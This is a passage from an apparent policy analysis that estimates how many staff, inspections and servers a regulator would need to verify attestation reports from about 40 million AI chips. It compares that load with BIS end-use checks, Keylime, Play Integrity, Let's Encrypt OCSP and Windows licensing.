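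Inspections are a tighter limit. If one case in ten can't be resolved from a desk, 14 a day would need a visit, or about 5,100 a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, about five a day for all the goods it controls. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did 88% of them. Divided among the 25 enforcement officials Kessler lists overseas, those checks come to about 65 per officer a year. Shavit assumed 1,000 inspections per inspector, although one visit to a data center can cover many chips.

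These results depend heavily on the repair notices. If the notices accounted for only half of the remaining silences instead of 90%, 540 cases a day would be left. The regulator would then need 90 analysts and 19,700 inspections a year, more than ten times the bureau's current number.

The bureau has grown slowly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that annual end-use checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. It also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and that 9% of its positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials overseas. At the current pace per officer, 65 officials could make about 4,200 checks a year, short of 5,100 even if they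 did nothing else.

The workload is growing too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a November rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and adds license requirements for five more countries.

An agency can mishandle checks even when it has few to do. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong over five years, about one every three days. Ninety-nine were still open long after they should have been closed, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the companies to a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The bureau's case system couldn't send reminders,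 so supervisors had to look up each check by hand. Software can add reminders cheaply, and a chip registry would need automatic reminders and deadlines from the start.

Inspectors would work more efficiently if they investigated all of a site's unresolved cases in one visit. If the 40 million chips were at 400 large sites, visiting each site every three months would take 1,600 visits a year, fewer than the bureau already makes. But a smuggler could have up to three months between the alert and the visit, so the regulator would need to keep some inspectors free for urgent cases.

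## Comparison with existing large-scale verification services

Several existing services handle more requests than a regulator would in the reference case. Most do less work per request or check their operators' own machines, so comparing raw request rates can be misleading. Published tests of attestation software are more similar to the regulator's task but much smaller in scale.

### Cloud companies checking their own servers

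Azure has "millions of servers", according to Microsoft's *Platform integrity and security overview*. Microsoft adds thousands more every day and reboots, refreshes or repairs thousands of others. It doesn't say how many attestations this involves.

The implied volume is small. If Azure had four million servers and each attested once a day, they would send 46 reports a second. To match the 11,111 reports a second in the reference case, each server would have to attest every six minutes. If only new and serviced machines attested, at 10,000 a day, Azure would verify one about every nine seconds.

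Azure also divides the work by running a separate attestation service in each cluster. If each cluster has 1,000 servers and each server attests daily, each service would receive one report every 86 seconds. Azure is therefore a precedent for many small verifiers under one owner rather than for a single national service.

Google's account of how it attests machines doesn't include a volume either. Its machines can contain several security chips that each sign a response, such as one for the main processor and another for the network card. If each machine in a fleet of four million were attested before ten jobs a day and returned five signed responses each time, the verifiers would receive 2,315 signatures a second, about a fifth of the reference rate.

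Google's design is more useful to a regulator than its attestation volume. The attestation policy for each machine is a signed file stored on that machine, so the verifier can fetch it along with the measurements instead of querying a database. Google also sends public keys and revocation lists to its verifiers in advance. This lets an attestation finish without any outside service, which matters because Google's job schedulers can't wait for a key server to recover.

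A chip regulator could copy the second idea by distributing revocation lists to all its sites. Storing policies on the chips' servers would help less, because the regulator would still have to update its record of which chips had reported, and checking the signature on each policy would add work.

Google has also found that most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, although some might be malicious. This supports the expectation that faulty updates would cause most of the failing reports a regulator receives. When failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems stop it automatically. A regulator couldn't stop a company's rollout in the same way, but it could warn other owners of the same chips.

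IBM is the only large operator in this comparison that has named its attestation software. In July 2021, Peters and Almasi reported that IBM had deployed Keylime in its cloud, partly to meet the compliance requirements of government and health-care customers. Servers must pass attestation before they run any customer's work. IBM continues to challenge them afterwards and withdraws any that fail. The company planned to extend Keylime to its entire cloud fleet.

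IBM didn't say in its announcement how many servers were involved or how often they attested, and the interval could greatly affect the number of reports. At Keylime's default of one report every two seconds, 22,222 servers would produce as many reports as 40 million chips reporting hourly. A cloud company with 100,000 servers on that setting would verify 50,000 reports a second. It is quite possible that someone already runs attestation at the reference rate and has never published the number.

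### What one Keylime server could verify

The original test of Keylime is a better guide to the hardware. In *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016) measured how many quotes (signed reports from TPMs) the verifier could fetch and check. The fastest setup checked up to 2,500 quotes a second on one server with a six-core Intel Xeon E5-2640 processor and 64 GB of memory.

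In the same study, a physical TPM took 725 milliseconds to produce a quote, while checking one took 4.64 milliseconds. To keep slow TPMs from holding up the verifier, the researchers used about 500 simulated machines that immediately returned a prebuilt quote. The rate rose in proportion to the number of worker processes until the server ran out of capacity. Schear and colleagues identify the number of cores and the amount of memory as the main limits.

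Five such servers could carry the reference case, with about 12% to spare. The three-site design described earlier would need 27.

The result can also be used to check the computing estimates. Six cores checking 2,500 quotes a second spend 2.4 milliseconds of core time on each quote. That is more than the 0.9 milliseconds budgeted for a chip report but well below the generous allowance of 15 milliseconds. At Keylime's speed, the reference case would need 27 cores.

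The 2.4 milliseconds is lower than the 4.64 milliseconds measured for one check, probably because this processor can run two threads on each core. Twelve threads, each taking 4.64 milliseconds per quote, would check 2,586 quotes a second, very close to the measured maximum.

Signature arithmetic was a small part of the work here too, and most of the time went to the surrounding Python software. Keylime can request a "deep quote", which combines a quote from a virtual machine's software TPM with one from the physical TPM below it. Checking a deep quote means verifying two signatures. It took 5.33 milliseconds, only 0.7 milliseconds (15%) longer than checking a quote with one signature.

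The test differed from verifying chip reports in important ways. Schear and colleagues used RSA signatures, which are quick to verify. A separate registrar had already checked each TPM's credentials when the machine enrolled, so the test resembles a chip verifier that has stored everything except the new signature. The prebuilt quotes couldn't contain a fresh nonce, so the test can't have fully exercised the nonce check. Each quote was also much smaller, at about 410 bytes (bandwidth divided by the number of quotes), compared with 10 kB for a chip report.

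Distance reduced the rate sharply. In a separate test with 50 worker processes and 250 simulated machines, the researchers added artificial network delays:

| Round trip to the machines | Quotes per second | Time per quote for each process |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 937 | 53 ms |
| 25 ms | 613 | 82 ms |
| 50 ms | 398 | 126 ms |
| 75 ms | 282 | 177 ms |
| 100 ms | 208 | 240 ms |
| 150 ms | 141 | 355 ms |

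The last column is 50 divided by the rate. The processes were mostly idle, and the column grows by roughly two milliseconds for every extra millisecond of round-trip time, as one would expect if a process opened a connection, sent a request and waited for each reply before moving on.

Taken literally, the 100-millisecond result means a distant regulator would need 54 servers for the reference case. A better design would let each server handle more exchanges at once. If each exchange takes 240 milliseconds, only about 2,700 would be in progress at any moment, a modest number for software that doesn't dedicate a process to each one. The company's server could also collect the GPU's evidence and send it when ready, so the regulator's machines wouldn't have to wait for it.

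Other verifiers of that period were slower. Schear and colleagues cite about 2,000 quotes a second for the earlier Cloud Verifier, on unspecified hardware, and 633 for Excalibur's monitor. Even at Excalibur's rate, 18 machines would be enough for the reference case.

*Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) provides a newer measurement, this one for signing. It describes WAWEL, a system in which one cryptographic card acts as the TPM for many virtual machines. The card could generate at most 7,500 quotes a second. According to the paper, this would serve 7,500 machines each attesting once a second, or 27,000 each attesting once an hour. The second number appears to be an error, since 7,500 quotes a second is 27 million an hour.

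WAWEL's result is relevant to how fast a regulator could sign its verdicts, not how fast it could check reports. A regulator that signed every verdict inside tamper-resistant hardware would need to make 11,111 signatures a second. Two cards as fast as WAWEL's would be enough, and the regulator wouldn't have to sign verdicts in batches.

### Limits on commercial attestation services

A regulator that wanted to buy attestation from an existing provider would find the standard request limits far too low. Intel (2025) limits its Trust Authority service to 1,000 requests every five minutes, or 3.3 a second, and to two a second in pilot environments. The documentation doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each customer separately.

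Intel allows 3.3 requests a second, and each request can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs, so its service could verify up to 96,000 GPUs an hour. A site with 100,000 GPUs reporting hourly would slightly exceed that limit. The reference case would need 417 times as many requests as Intel allows.

Intel also caps each request at 500 kB. Eight reports of today's size fit easily, but with complete ML-DSA-87 certificate chains they would total about 515 kB when sent as text. A customer would then have to split them across several requests or leave out certificates the service already had.

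Nvidia announced that from August 15, 2025, it would require an access key for its attestation services and limit the rate of requests made without one. The notice covers the cloud verifier, the reference files and the revocation service, but does not specify the rate limit. Nvidia promises commercial licenses and free access for research. A regulator that ran its own verifier would still need an agreement with Nvidia for the reference files and the revocation service, unless it obtained the same data another way.

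Apple's App Attest lets an app prove to its developer's server that it is a genuine copy on a genuine Apple device. In *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an answer marked as coming from an engineer recommends adding at most 10 million users a day and making fewer than 100 attestation calls a second. These are guidelines rather than fixed limits, but Apple may ask a developer to slow down if use is heavy. The two guidelines are slightly inconsistent, since adding 10 million users a day means an average of 116 a second.

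An app needs to make the attestation call only once per installation, so App Attest is closer to enrolling a chip than to checking it every hour. At 100 calls a second, enrolling 40 million chips would take 4.6 days. The same rate would support hourly reports from only 360,000 chips.

These limits protect a shared service from any one customer, so they don't show how much a company's servers can handle in total. Google publishes both a per-app limit and a total volume for Play Integrity, which performs a similar job for Android apps. By default, an app can make 10,000 requests a day, according to Google's *Setup* page. The whole service handles over 20 billion checks a day, as much as two million apps would generate at the default quota.

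### Play Integrity and the Android fleet

Google reported in February 2026 that Play Integrity performs 20 billion checks a day. That averages 231,000 a second, about 21 times the reference rate. There are far more Android devices than there would be chips in any plausible fleet. Google says that another of its protections covers 2.8 billion Android devices. Spread over that many devices, Play Integrity's checks would average about seven per device per day, compared with 24 per chip on an hourly schedule.

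Many of these checks probably involve less work than a chip report. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* distinguishes two kinds of request:

- A classic request makes a fresh assessment of the device. It takes a few seconds, and Google recommends it only for occasional, valuable actions.
- A standard request uses results cached on the phone and takes a few hundred milliseconds. Apps can make one whenever a user does something that needs checking.

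Google doesn't say how many of the checks are fresh assessments. If one in twenty were, there would be about 11,600 fresh assessments a second, slightly above the reference rate. The other 95% of checks would resemble the short authenticated messages that a chip could send between full attestations.

Play Integrity is a better precedent than Azure in one respect, because Google doesn't own the phones. Some owners modify them, and some apps run on emulators that imitate phones. Google warns that abusers commonly generate valid results on real devices and pass them to bots running elsewhere. To help developers detect this, Google tells them roughly how many requests a device has made in the past hour.

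The same trick would be harder with AI chips. An app's server generally checks only that a request comes from some genuine phone, so one genuine phone can produce attestations for many fake ones. A regulator would expect one report from each serial number. A genuine GPU in an unauthorized location could still produce its own report, but it couldn't produce a second GPU's report unless somebody had extracted that GPU's key.

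Few developers have adopted the Android service where they are free to choose. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for code that refers to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. Among apps with at least a million downloads, 9.3% referred to Play Integrity, compared with 2.5% of banking apps. Most of the code that calls the service came from third-party packages.

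The study counts apps rather than users, so a few very popular apps could account for most of the 20 billion checks despite low adoption. Because adoption is low, a regulator shouldn't infer much about voluntary participation from the size of the Android service.

SafetyNet also shows that apps can keep referring to a verifier after it shuts down. Google shut it down in January 2025. Of the 104 government apps in MacDonald and Herwig's main sample that referred to either service a few months later, 88 referred only to SafetyNet. The pattern was similar for banking apps, and the researchers infer that the check in those apps either wasn't protecting anything essential or let users through when it failed.

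A chip regulator would need to support old report formats for the life of the chips and decide in advance what a chip does if the service disappears. If chips kept running without the service, lawful owners could continue working, but violators would have a reason to block the connection.

### Let's Encrypt's revocation service

Web browsers have used OCSP, the protocol behind Nvidia's revocation service, to check whether a website's certificate is still valid. Aas reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt answered about 340 billion of these requests a month at its peak in 2025, with more than 140,000 a second at its content delivery network and 15,000 a second at its own servers. The content delivery network's rate is consistent with 340 billion requests over a 28-day month; over 30 days, the average would be 131,000 a second.

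A content delivery network keeps copies of recent answers on servers around the world. If thousands of browsers ask about the same certificate, the network can send them all the same signed response, so Let's Encrypt's own servers receive only a small part of the traffic. According to figures that Helme, a security researcher, obtained from Aas in late 2024, the network received 83 billion requests a week and 11 billion reached Let's Encrypt. The network answered about 87% of requests from stored copies.

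A chip verifier couldn't use stored answers this way, because each report contains a new nonce and a new signature. The fair comparison is therefore with the 15,000 requests a second at Let's Encrypt's own servers, which is still 35% above the reference rate.

Those requests don't all need the same amount of computation either. Since 2022, Let's Encrypt has stored each certificate's status in a database and signed responses on request. It keeps the signed responses in Redis, an in-memory data store, so a request may need a database lookup and a new signature, or only a copy from Redis. A regulator's verifier would always have to check a signature, which with AWS-LC takes 2.4 times as long as signing.

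Let's Encrypt redesigned the system because it risked losing the delivery network. In 2022, it was receiving about 100,000 requests a second, and the network normally handled 98% to 99% of them. Christofferson explains in *Let's Encrypt improves how we manage OCSP responses* that before the redesign, the organization's own servers could handle at most 6% of the traffic. Anything much above that risked slow answers, errors or refused connections.

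Engineers tested the new system by deleting cached answers from the network. They began with one-sixteenth of the cache, which sent about 12,500 requests a second to Let's Encrypt. They then deleted an eighth, a quarter, a half and finally all of it, and the servers remained responsive throughout.

The first step alone exceeded the reference rate. The later steps must have produced larger surges, but Christofferson doesn't give their rates. Multiplying 12,500 by 16 could give the wrong figure, because the network starts caching answers again as soon as it receives them, so the number of requests that get through depends on how quickly the cache refills. The final test shows that the system survived losing its cache, but not that it could answer every request itself for hours.

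A regulator could borrow the method by asking a sixteenth of the fleet to report at once, then an eighth, and so on, before imposing penalties. In the reference case, the first group would have 2.5 million chips. If they all responded within a minute, the verifier would receive about 41,700 extra reports a second. That would test its queues and retry rules at a scale small enough for engineers to stop the test if needed.

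There is no published cost for the OCSP service run by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that relies on contributions. Aas says the service took considerable resources every year. The content delivery company Akamai also donated its network for ten years, so Let's Encrypt's spending would understate the full cost.

An outage of Let's Encrypt's OCSP service mattered less than an outage of a chip-licensing service would. Helme explains that browsers generally skip the check and accept the certificate if the OCSP service doesn't respond, which he thinks makes the check pointless. A regulator that licensed chips would need better availability than Let's Encrypt did.

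Let's Encrypt closed the service in August 2025 and now publishes revocation lists instead. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because each request revealed which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Requests about individual GPUs would similarly show Nvidia which chips a regulator was checking and when. Downloading complete lists would avoid this and also reduce the load.

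### Windows licensing and government systems

The closest commercial parallel to an operating license for chips is probably the service that authorizes copies of Windows, which Microsoft moved to Azure in 2025. Shekhar (2025), in *Announcing*, says the service processes "billions of licensing requests and related cryptographic operations each day" and calls it the highest-throughput cryptographic workload ever run on Azure.

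Two billion a day would average 23,000 a second, about twice the reference rate. However, the count combines requests with the operations needed to answer them. If each request required four operations, the two billion would consist of 400 million requests and 1.6 billion operations, and the request rate would be 4,600 a second. The comparison also depends on the kind of cryptography, because operations with a shared secret key take far less computing than public-key signature checks. Shekhar doesn't give the proportion of each.

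Windows licensing shares a difficulty with a chip rule, because the customer controls the computer and may want to avoid the license. Microsoft protects its signing keys in high-throughput hardware security modules and runs the service, which previously ran in its own high-security data centers, in several regions. Shekhar reports that performance is at least as good as before, so a regulator wouldn't necessarily need a dedicated building to protect its keys. It might still want one, because a cloud company hosting the verifier could also own many of the chips under inspection.

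Governments already require central reporting on a similar scale. US brokers and exchanges must send records of stock and options orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to reconstruct trading. It receives billions of records each trading day, while the reference rate is slightly under one billion a day. Firms can send each day's records in bulk by the next morning. The firms' own computer systems produce these records, and no tamper-resistant chip signs each one, so the database is a better precedent for collecting and storing mandatory reports than for verifying them.

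India's Aadhaar identity system is closer to verification. It compares a fingerprint, iris scan, face or one-time code with a central record when a person claims a benefit or opens an account. It handles tens of millions of authentications a day, or hundreds a second. This is well below the reference rate, but matching a fingerprint is a different kind of work from checking a cryptographic signature. People using Aadhaar also usually want the check to succeed and will try again if it fails, whereas the owner of a diverted chip would prefer that the regulator never receive a report from it.

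### The published rates side by side

The table includes measured rates, service limits and one derived figure, so the numbers aren't all directly comparable. The services with the highest rates either reuse answers or don't report how much fresh cryptographic work they do. Keylime's test is the closest match for the work of verifying attestations, and Let's Encrypt's own servers are the closest match for the rate.

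| Service | Operator | Date | Requests per second | Work per request | Main difference from chip reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip verifier, reference case | A regulator | Hypothetical | 11,111 | Check one to six signatures, compare 64 measurements, update a record | |
| Keylime test | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 2016 | Up to 2,500 per server | Check one signature and compare measurements | Prebuilt quotes from simulated machines |
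| Azure, if 4 million servers attest daily | Microsoft | Derived | 46 | Check a signed startup log | Microsoft owns the servers and verifies them by cluster |
| Trust Authority | Intel | 2025 | 3.3 (limit) | Verify up to eight GPUs | A service limit, not a measure of capacity |
| App Attest | Apple | Undated | Under 100 per app (advice) | Attest a newly installed app | Once per installation |
| Play Integrity | Google | 2026 | 231,000 | Judge an app and its device | Standard requests use results cached on the phone |
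| OCSP, delivery network | Akamai, for Let's Encrypt | 2025 | 140,000 | Return a signed answer, usually a stored one | One answer serves many browsers |
| OCSP, own servers | Let's Encrypt | 2025 | 15,000 | Look up a certificate's status and sign if necessary | Signs answers instead of checking reports |
| OCSP, first surge test | Let's Encrypt | 2022 | 12,500 | Same as above | A short test |
| Windows licensing | Microsoft | 2025 | 23,000, if "billions" means two billion a day | Licensing requests and cryptographic operations, counted together | Unknown share of public-key work |
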